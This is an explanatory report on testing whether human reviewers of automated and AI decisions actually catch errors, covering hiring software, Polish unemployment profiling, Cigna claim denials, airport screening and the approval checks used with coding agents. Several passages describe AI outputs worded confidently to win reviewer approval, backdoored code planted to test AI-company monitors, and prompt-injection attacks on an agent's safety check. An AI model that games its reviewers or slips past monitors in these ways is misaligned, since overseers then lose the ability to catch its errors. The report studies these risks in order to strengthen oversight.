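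The manager's habit may suit the employer, which needs enough good candidates and not necessarily all of them. But it harms the 25 suitable people who never had a chance, and reading the green pile more carefully would not help them.

If the software marks people red because they lack a driving licence that the job requires, though, a glance is enough to confirm it. The ICO accepts that employers may use software to apply specific criteria that a person has set in advance. But the manager can't judge a "fit" score for qualities such as adaptability without reading the answers behind it.

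Employers can fix the problem by having someone properly consider every applicant, or by admitting that the software rejects some of them and providing the safeguards. The second may be the more honest choice for a firm with thousands of applicants. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% already automated rejections entirely.

The recruitment findings also cast doubt on official figures about automated decisions. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers it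 interviewed for the recruitment study described their tools in much the same way, and the ICO found that those tools were in practice deciding alone. The assessment also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those answers show that businesses believe they are reviewing outputs, but the employers in the recruitment study believed that too.

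### Polish clerks and unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, frontline staff asked questions in a computer-based interview, the system scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. Some questions that looked open had preset answers. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22.

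A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the third profile were formally excluded from most employment programmes and had no way to appeal.

The clerk who interviewed the person could change the profile, but clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. They therefore corrected fewer than a fifth of the wrong profiles if 5% were wrong, but could have corrected all of them if only 0.5% were.

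Trust in the software probably doesn't explain why clerks rarely changed the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. These are the views of job centres, not of individual clerks. Accounts of the system also mention lack of time and fear of supervisors' reactions.

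By the ICO's criteria, the clerks had the relevant information, because they had just spoken to the person, and they could act before the profile took effect. Their discretion was weaker, because a clerk who is allowed to change a profile but expects trouble for doing so has no real authority to change it. More training in how the scores worked would have done little to fix this. Where clerks had no time to think about a profile, they weren't assessing it either.

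However, the rate may understate the clerks' influence, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen answers that produced it, and the log would show no change. The ICO's draft doesn't count entering data as meaningful involvement. That makes sense for someone who types in a date of birth, but less so for someone who picks one of 22 answers knowing how it will affect the score.

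Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that an act of parliament should have set out what data the system could use. A court could accept that argument without considering whether the clerks reviewed anything.

### Doctors at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment on each claim for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a doctor to sign off on the rejection. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

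Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software that matches codes and uses no AI. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, most claims it handles are paid automatically, and the review comes after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Patients can still receive a bill they expected their insurer to pay, and can appeal.

The GDPR doesn't cover this American dispute, but the facts of the case are useful for testing the concept. The doctors had medical training and the authority to approve a claim. If the report is right, they didn't consider the relevant data, just as the hiring manager didn't for the red applicants. Nobody can open a medical file and weigh it in about a second. The 1.2-second average could include a few slow reviews, but not many.

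Cigna's point about simple software makes the case harder to classify. Under the ICO's draft, a system doesn't make a decision if it only applies a rule that a person set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. By the same reasoning, one could argue that people at Cigna made the decision when they wrote the list of accepted treatments. But medical necessity can depend on the patient, while a shop doesn't promise to consider exceptions for individual customers. If someone's entitlement depends on a doctor's individual judgement, applying a list can't replace that judgement, even if the software is simple.

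Patients in California filed a proposed class action against Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had used PxDx in place of the individual review by a doctor that their plans and state law required. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The claims depend on what Cigna promised and what state law requires, so even a win for the patients wouldn't create a general standard for human review.

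### No required detection rate

Article 22 of the GDPR, the SCHUFA judgment, the UK statute, the ICO's draft, Article 14 of the AI Act and California's rules don't specify what share of bad outputs a reviewer must catch. They also set no limit on false rejections and no minimum time per case.

The AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical standard for human review in its rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, and the second reviewer adds little if both tend to miss the same ones.

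Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, and its provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act does not require anyone to state how accurate the person overseeing the system is.

The laws mostly regulate a reviewer's powers, training and conduct, and a reviewer can meet all of these requirements but catch few of the AI's errors. The very experienced radiologists who often gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion could probably have satisfied the ICO's criteria in every case, since someone who reads the whole file and then defers to the AI has taken the relevant data into account.

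The criteria can also favour the less effective of two arrangements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are bad. A reviewer who opens every file but catches only 20% of the bad decisions will correct 20 of them. Another who properly reads a random third of the files and catches 80% of the bad decisions there will correct about 27. The first might pass the ICO's test, while the second would fail it for the two thirds of people whose files went unread.

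There are reasons not to set a legal minimum for the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. A rate that would be acceptable for marketing emails would be far too low for cancer scans. In hiring, people may disagree about which rejections were mistakes, so no one could calculate the rate without first agreeing on what a good decision is. A required rate on its own would also encourage reviewers to reject more AI outputs, including correct ones. And the right to have a person consider one's case may be worth protecting even when it doesn't improve accuracy, much as a defendant is entitled to a hearing however clear the evidence.

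Without a measure of results, an organisation can comply by documenting effort. The records that the ICO wants could show that a reviewer opened each file, spent four minutes on it and had the power to reject the output, but not what the reviewer would have done with a bad one.

The UK wouldn't need a new act of Parliament to require employers to test whether their reviewers catch errors. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. A minister could use that power to rule that a review doesn't count if the employer has never tested the reviewer this way, but could also use it to rule that a brief look at a dashboard is enough.

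## How a regulator could test human review

A regulator would have to test reviewers to find out what they would do with a bad output. At least five tests could help, and each exposes some problems better than others.

| Test | Automatic approval | Deference to the AI | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Strong evidence | Can't separate it from not looking | Only if the errors resemble the AI's current ones |
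| Changing or hiding the AI's suggestion | Some evidence | Strong evidence | Useful if only tone or length changes |
| Blind re-review by experts | Shows missed errors but not their cause | Shows missed errors but not their cause | Strong evidence if repeated over time |
| Logs of time and overrides | Strong evidence only in extreme cases | Weak evidence | Little evidence |
| Forecasting verdicts from the AI's output | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence | Can suggest which features sway reviewers |

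### Seeded errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors. An inspector mixes bad outputs into the normal queue at random, and the software blocks each one from taking effect after the reviewer has given a verdict. At a bank, the inspector might write a fictional loan file in which the AI's summary states a higher income than the payslips show.

The inspector also needs outputs known to be good, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends scoring false alarms as well as misses, on new cases that independent experts have already judged. It adds that the results apply only to the kinds of error the inspector planted. A reviewer who approves outputs with planted errors as often as good outputs is approving automatically, at least for those kinds of error.

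The test doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. A reviewer who never opened the payslips will get the same score as one who saw the lower income but trusted the AI.

A reviewer's score can also be much higher than that of the whole system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of AI agents at AI companies. The company would then count how many get past both its automated monitors and its staff. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of the flaws, a filter passes half of the flagged ones to a person, and the person recognises 80% of those. A test of the person alone would give 80%, but the company would catch only 36%. The share that reaches a person can be far smaller than half. According to the paper, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents'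 work a week, and people review about 50.

A rejection must also stop the output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every route to the action, and whether a changed action needs new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit, although it was meant to reserve decisions for people.

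### Changing or hiding the AI's suggestion

To measure deference, the inspector can give two groups of reviewers the same loan files but randomly vary what the AI appears to recommend. Suppose each group gives 100 verdicts. If reviewers grant 80% of the loans when shown "grant" and 40% when shown "refuse", the recommendation has changed the approval rate by 40 percentage points, give or take about 12. Anthropic's coin-flip trial with analysts used the same principle.

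Some of the shift in reviewers' decisions toward the AI's suggestion may be reasonable, since a suggestion from an accurate AI is evidence. The inspector should therefore include files that clearly contradict the suggestion. If the software records which documents reviewers opened, those records can help the inspector distinguish reviewers who never saw the contradiction from those who saw it and deferred to the AI.

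The same method can test whether an AI system could game the review. The inspector rewrites a random half of the summaries to sound more confident, without changing any facts. If reviewers approve the rewritten summaries more often, a system trained on approval could learn to sound confident to get approved, though this doesn't prove that any system has done so.

Hiding the suggestion shows how well reviewers do on their own. Gan and Gan compare their performance with and without an automated checker, using the sensitivity measure *d′*. If the AI's evidence and the reviewer's are independent and the reviewer combines them perfectly, then

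*d′*(together)² = *d′*(reviewer alone)² + *d′*(AI alone)².

A reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 and an AI with a *d′* of 2.0 should reach 2.5 together. At a false rejection rate of 5%, they would catch about 80% of errors, compared with 44% for the reviewer alone and 64% for the AI alone. If they reach only 2.0 together, the reviewer has added nothing. The reviewer may have deferred to the AI, or both may have relied on the same evidence. The formula works best when the AI gives a graded score, because a pass or fail discards information.

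A test that always leaves the AI switched on can miss a serious drop in error detection when the AI fails. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a highly accurate checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. With a less accurate checker, which gave the organisation more reason to keep its staff in practice, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and aren't measurements of real staff.

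*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a version for everyday use, in which reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The organisation can then see how often the two disagree and how often reviewers change their judgement, and experts can check whether the changes were improvements. But reviewers who expect to see the AI's answer a moment later may put little effort into their first judgement.

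### Blind re-review by independent experts

Seeded errors may differ from the AI's real errors. In a blind re-review, experts re-examine real cases without knowing what the AI suggested or what the reviewer decided. As in the unannounced audits described earlier, the experts need more time and better information than the reviewer had.

The sample must include rejected outputs as well as approved ones. Suppose a bank's reviewers approved 9,700 loan recommendations and rejected 300. Experts check all 300 rejections and find that the reviewers were right to reject 60. They also check a random 970 of the approvals and find 4 bad ones, which suggests about 40 among all the approvals. The reviewers therefore caught 60 of about 100 bad recommendations and rejected 240 of about 9,900 good ones, or 2.4%.

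Even after 1,270 expert reviews, the detection rate is very uncertain. The sample contained only 4 misses, so the total number of misses among all the approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 102, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%.

Experts' mistakes can distort the estimate even more. If experts wrongly mark one good recommendation in 100 as bad, they will report about 10 false misses among the 970 approvals, more than twice the number of real ones. A second expert should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone blames the reviewer.

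Blind re-review is the best of the five tests for gaming, because it uses the AI's current work. If approval rises over a year but experts find more bad outputs among the approved ones, the AI may have become better at winning approval. The reviewers may also have become more lenient. To check, the investigator should give reviewers an old batch of outputs they haven't seen. If they catch old errors as well as ever but miss new ones, the outputs have probably changed.

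A cheaper method is to wait for errors to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they found each defect during human review, after review but before the work went into use, or after it went into use. This works well for software, where a bug often causes a visible failure, but badly for hiring, where the employer usually hears nothing more about an applicant it wrongly rejected.

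### Logs of time and overrides

Using logs takes little extra work because most systems already keep them, but average review times can hide whether a reviewer spends longer on hard cases. Suppose three quarters of each reviewer's cases are easy. One reviewer spends 40 seconds on each easy case and four minutes on each hard one, and another spends 90 seconds on every case. Both average 90 seconds, but only the first gives hard cases more attention.

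The regulator should break down review times and override rates by case difficulty, as rated by someone who hasn't seen the verdicts. Reviewers who take equally long over easy and hard cases may not be reading them, although they may also be working to a quota. An average of about one second for a medical file, as reported at Cigna, is strong evidence by itself that reviewers aren't reading the files, but an average of four minutes proves little.

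*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That argument is persuasive only when the reviewer has seen enough cases. If the machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of never needing to override it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest tracking review times and overrides together with the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

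For AI agents, how long a harmful action continues also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. A log that recorded only the start of the review would have made the response look excellent.

### Forecasting verdicts from the AI's output

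In this test, an analyst predicts each of the reviewer's verdicts from the AI's output alone, then predicts it again using both the output and an independent expert's assessment of the case. If the assessment makes the predictions more accurate, the reviewer's verdicts contain information about the case that the AI's output didn't provide.

Suppose an AI recommended 1,000 loans and the reviewer approved 950. Experts judge that 100 of the recommendations were bad, and the reviewer rejected 30 of those and 20 of the 900 good ones. A forecaster who gives every loan a 5% chance of rejection has a log-loss of 0.199. A forecaster who also knows which loans the experts judged bad can lower this to 0.157, about a fifth less. For Ben, the loan reviewer who follows the AI whatever the file contains, knowing the experts' assessments would not improve the forecast.

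The analyst can also add features such as the length of the summary or how confident its wording is. If these help to predict approval among outputs that experts rate equally good, reviewers may be responding to style. Confident wording could also go with evidence that the experts overlooked, so the inspector would need to confirm the result by rewriting randomly chosen summaries.

A careful reviewer like Anna also agrees with a good AI, so an accurate forecast of a reviewer's decisions is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for finding fault with the reviewer.

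### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to catch 80% of errors, and one reviewer catches 15 of 30 errors planted as a test. The 95% interval for the reviewer's true detection rate is about 33% to 67%, which rules out 80%. A reviewer with a long-run detection rate of 80% for such errors would catch 15 or fewer in less than one in 4,000 tests.

Thirty errors are much less useful for showing that a reviewer is good. A reviewer who catches all 30 could still have a true miss rate close to 10%. It takes about 60 errors without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%, and about 300 to show one below 1%.

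| Errors caught | Observed detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

A pass mark of 24 out of 30 would therefore misjudge many reviewers. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% would fail 39% of the time, and one whose true rate is 70% would pass 16% of the time. If the regulator acted only when a reviewer caught 19 or fewer, the highest score whose interval excludes 80%, it would wrongly fail the 80% reviewer in about 3% of tests, but it would also pass many reviewers whose true rate is somewhat below 80%.

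Waiting for natural errors takes longer than seeding them. At an error rate of 1%, it takes about 3,000 cases to get 30 real errors, and experts have to check all 3,000 to find them. A reviewer who reads 70 files a day would need 43 working days to get through those cases. If 2% of the files were seeded errors, the same reviewer would see 30 of them in about 21 working days. Reading those 30 files would take three hours at six minutes each.

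A regulator that wants to judge a firm rather than individual reviewers can combine the reviewers' results. If 20 reviewers are each given 30 seeded errors, the regulator gets 600 verdicts and a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more if the reviewers differ a lot in skill.

Measuring the false rejection rate also requires enough good cases. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 bad and 100 good cases, an estimated *d′* of about 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of good cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16. Good cases are usually easier to find than bad ones, since most of the AI's real outputs are good and experts only have to confirm that they are.

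### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without the added image, so that the test doesn't hide a real weapon. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum need extra training.

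*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport. The data covered 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners, who knew that the system was monitoring them. The system added a fake item to the images of about 2.9% of bags.

The researchers compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower share than they caught in the projected images. But screeners who did better with fake items also did better with real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which for a typical screener means a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners,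 but they overstate how many real items screeners will find.

Difficulty mattered much more than these differences between screeners. The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. A screener who found 90% of the items in the simplest tests would find only about half in the most complex. A firm that chose its own seeded errors could therefore largely determine its result by choosing how hard they were to find.

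Screeners caught more of the fake items as the years passed. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved through training and experience or had come to recognise the images. The airport's two image libraries each showed about 250 objects from four angles. Over four years, each screener saw about 1,650 projected images on average, and would have seen each object about three times if the airport had never replaced any images. It replaced at least a tenth of them each year.

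As scores rose, it became harder to tell good screeners from average ones. At first, about 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is suitable for a first indication. By the last six months, it took 189. For a reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when the result affects someone's job, it took 728, more than any screener had seen. A human reviewer's score on 30 errors seeded in AI outputs is therefore a poor basis for a bonus or a dismissal.

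Some fake items looked fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images and found 34% unrealistic, for example because an object seemed to pass through a shoe or because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for those with a bag. A screener could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Similarly, a recruiter might notice that a fictional applicant's former employer doesn't exist.

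Reviewers may also resent the test. For *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) spent two years studying an Italian airport and found that a change to its threat image projection had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

### Covert inspections

Covert tests avoid artificial images by sending a real person with a real object through the checkpoint. In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got prohibited items past airport security in 67 of 70 tests, according to officials who spoke to ABC News. The detection rate was 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%.

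We can't tell from the gap between 4% and the European airport's 79% which screeners were better. The American teams were trying to defeat the whole checkpoint, including its scanners and searches, whereas Buser and colleagues counted only items in bags that went through the X-ray. In one American test, an agent was stopped after setting off a scanner alarm, but staff then failed to find a fake explosive taped to the agent's back. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in 2008 that a covert test can fail because of equipment, staff or procedures. A bank would have the same difficulty if a bad loan got through because the reviewer's screen never showed the payslips.

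Publicity may have improved performance. After the 2015 results, the department opened a training academy and changed its procedures. A source told ABC News that the results of the next round, in 2017, were better, though lawmakers still called them poor. The two rounds may have differed in difficulty, so the improvement isn't certain.

According to a 2019 GAO report, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015. The GAO later described how the TSA redesigned the programme in 2016 and hired statisticians so that the results might apply to airports nationwide. HSToday, a trade publication, reports that GAO staff observed 26 of the tests and found that the testing had improved but the new process for fixing security weaknesses hadn't fully worked.

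Findings can also lead to no action if the organisation being tested controls them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified audit with undercover tests that raised serious concerns about screening and then stalled inside the department. The investigators had asked whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to let passengers keep their shoes on.

### Known answers in laboratories and content labelling

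American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients. The inspector knows the correct results but the laboratory doesn't, and a laboratory that fails to process the test samples faces sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues cite this as a precedent for testing AI companies. Laboratory testing resembles AI review more closely than airport screening does, because a laboratory's results can include both false alarms and misses.

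Companies that pay people to label images or judge abusive posts often mix in items whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many wrong. This is cheap because one item can test thousands of people. But reusing items makes them easier to recognize, because workers can tell each other which ones are tests, and a post that keeps turning up is probably a test. Known-answer items also tend to be clear-cut, because the company needs answers that nobody can dispute, so a moderator may label them all correctly and still be unreliable on sarcasm or borderline threats.

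### Objections to testing reviewers

A seeded error could do harm if it reached a live system, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the test would then become an incident. The safest design has software block the seeded output even if the reviewer approves it, so harm would occur only if the software also failed. Inspectors should also invent a loan file instead of altering a real applicant's. For urgent work such as emergency scans, the only acceptable test may be to have reviewers check old cases outside working hours, even though they will then know they are being tested.

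Seeding also makes errors more common, which by itself leads people to catch a larger share of them. The reviewer with a *d′* of 2 described earlier would sensibly catch only about 10% of errors when 1% of outputs are bad, but about 23% if seeded errors raised that to 3%. A short test could therefore more than double the reviewer's apparent detection rate. Permanent seeding, as at airports, solves much of this problem because reviewers always work under test conditions, though they also reject a few more good outputs.

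Firms and staff may prepare for the test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The regulator can reduce this bias by announcing that it will test but not when, writing its own seeded errors and basing new ones on recent real mistakes. Some bias will remain, so it is safer to read a score as an upper estimate, which makes a bad score stronger evidence that review is weak.

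A crude measure, such as an override quota, can make review worse. If a regulator requires reviewers to override 5% of outputs but the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would have to reject 40 good outputs in every 1,000. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent correction isn't necessarily good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well as counting them. If the regulator measures both how many errors reviewers catch and how many good outputs they reject, reviewers have no reason to make pointless overrides.

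Somebody must still decide what score is good enough. One approach starts from how many bad outputs the public should have to tolerate. If *e* is the AI's error rate and *t* is the tolerable share of outputs that are bad and get through, then

required detection rate = 1 − *t*/*e*.

If the AI's error rate is 2% and the limit after review is 0.5%, reviewers must catch 75% of errors. If the AI's error rate rises to 5%, they must catch 90%, so a pass mark fixed at 75% would be too lenient. The limit is a political choice, and the firm shouldn't make it alone when patients or borrowers bear the harm. In hiring, where people disagree about who deserves a job, the regulator could restrict the test to plain errors, such as a summary that omits a required qualification the applicant has.

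Regulators already set minimum standards for people who supervise machines. To stay on active status, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an annual operating test. Anyone who works fewer shifts needs 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for people who check AI, in which the detection rate they must maintain determines how much they practise. Rules about practice are of limited use unless someone records how much practice people get. In 2016, auditors found that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

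### Laux and institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), argues that institutions should expect human overseers to fail, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux takes the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory. Democracies assume that officials may abuse power, and therefore limit terms of office, demand reasons for decisions and let courts overturn them.

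Laux draws six principles from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability and transparency. Under these principles, a bank's reviewer might give reasons for approvals as well as rejections, serve for a fixed term and share the most important decisions with a colleague. The principles don't set a standard for how well reviewers must perform, but tests could make them more concrete. For instance, the bank could renew a reviewer's mandate only after a seeded-error test and publish the combined results.

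Some evidence supports starting from distrust. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Green's 2022 study of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally can't perform the functions those policies give them. Distrust also has drawbacks, because reasons take time to write and a reviewer who has already decided can produce plausible ones.

Before testing reviewers, a regulator has to know which errors each one is supposed to catch. Gaube and colleagues offer auditors and regulators a template for recording each person's tasks, authority and information. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found two official overseers and a risk that neither would feel responsible, which scoring each reviewer separately would not have revealed.

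### What regulators can already do

Data protection authorities in the EU can already carry out audits, demand information and enter premises under Article 58 of the GDPR. In the UK, the ICO can issue an assessment notice that requires an organisation to let ICO staff inspect documents, watch the processing of personal data and interview employees. These powers should be enough for the tests that use existing records, namely blind re-review, log analysis and forecasting.

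A regulator without an explicit power to plant errors in a firm's review queue could seek the firm's agreement, or ask the firm to run the test and then audit it. A clear legal duty on firms to take part would be more reliable, and UK ministers could create one through their power to define meaningful human involvement. Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can request technical testing of a high-risk system when its documents don't settle whether someone broke the law. It is unclear whether that testing could include the people who oversee the system.

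No regulator appears to have published a seeded-error test of people who review AI outputs. The ICO's draft impact assessment relies on what organisations say about their own checking.

AI companies have tested their automated monitors more extensively than their human reviewers. Apollo Research, which published the proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, has planted failures in agents' work to test monitoring tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's planted-command study used hired testers, not safety reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

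Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard that covers seeded flaws. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. The published version of what they call the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far left out most of the decisive evidence, and one planned check was dropped partway through the work.

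## Whether to repair human review or replace it

If reviewers miss most errors and software misses few, an organisation might do better without the reviewers. The argument for replacing them has three premises:

1. Reviewers catch few errors in routine approvals.
2. An automated check catches more of them.
3. The purpose of review is to catch errors.

If all three premises are true, the check should replace the reviewer. But each premise is true for only some kinds of work.

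### Screeners who corrected faulty scores

The first premise fits the permission prompts of coding agents, where Anthropic's testers rejected only about one dangerous command in seven. It fits other work less well. Airport screeners caught 79% of prohibited items in covert tests, and staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their software's mistakes.

The hotline's screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A technical fault fed the tool some wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost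 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The county later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated and in 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to send the underestimated cases for investigation.

Screeners were less likely to correct scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They overruled it for 34% of all reports in this group, and for 43% of those that the fault had put there.

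De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners had the call itself and the county's records, where the correct data remained available, and that they had learned to screen before the tool existed. But the study looked back at ordinary decisions, so it can't show which of these mattered. It also counts a score as wrong only if correct data would have changed it. Screeners may have been much worse at spotting cases where the data were right but the tool's prediction was poor.

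### Who tested the automated check

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from Anthropic, which makes both the coding agent and the check that blocked 89% of the planted commands. Anthropic also arranged for two outside firms to test the check. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so this result is weak evidence about the check itself.

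Yan provides some evidence from outside the company, although the model was Anthropic's. Before the simulated day of email, travel and shopping, Yan had the model judge each of the 18 actions. If its judgments had been final, it would have blocked all 7 unrequested actions and 3 of the 11 necessary ones (27%). People who judged every action themselves blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the necessary ones. With only seven unrequested actions, though, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%. Yan also cites a benchmark in which, when requests were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

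An agent and a checker from the same firm may also miss the same mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the project" and the agent deletes a folder of old results. A checker built on a similar model may read the request the same way and allow the deletion. Planted commands can't reveal this problem, because people chose them and the agent never judged them to be sensible. A better test would use the agent's own past mistakes, or compare the check with one from another company. Human reviewers may not catch what the check misses, since Anthropic's testers caught only six commands that it let through.

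Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of success stories published by Anthropic, describes some customers who do. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses the check for most work but verifies each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. For these users, the check has replaced routine approvals, and they still review the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

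### When someone has a right to a hearing

Even a check that caught every error couldn't fully replace a reviewer who also has to listen to the people affected. Someone who loses a benefit for missing an appointment may have an explanation that doesn't fit any field in the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, warns that automated decisions threaten due process because those subject to them often get no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge them. Green also accepts the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

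This is a reason to keep reviewers who listen to applicants. A clerk who approves a refusal in five seconds gives the applicant no hearing, so the applicant would lose little if software replaced that clerk. An agency could let software decide first and have staff hear anyone who objects, but Green and EPIC both doubt that a right to object protects people well enough.

Some decisions also need a person to answer for them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied when people feel responsible for what a machine does. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone and chose how to respond in ten emergencies. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible, while those with two, four or six did not differ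 reliably from one another.

All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it couldn't save the drone. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a single proposal is in much the same position if rejecting it achieves nothing. Participants with one action made the best decisions because the AI had left them the right one. Cutting the choice from six actions to two didn't reliably improve decisions, so in this experiment restricting the choice made the drone safer only when participants had no real choice left.

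The participants reported how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The researchers mention the danger that an employer could produce this feeling by adding a second option that no sensible person would choose.

Neither consideration applies to most of what a coding agent does. For example, nobody has a right to a hearing about whether an agent may list the files in a folder. The third premise is therefore largely true for this kind of work.

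### Rules that make a flawed system acceptable

Green mainly criticises the rules that require review. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, of which 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these documents require, and that the promise of oversight makes governments more willing to adopt bad algorithms.

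One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

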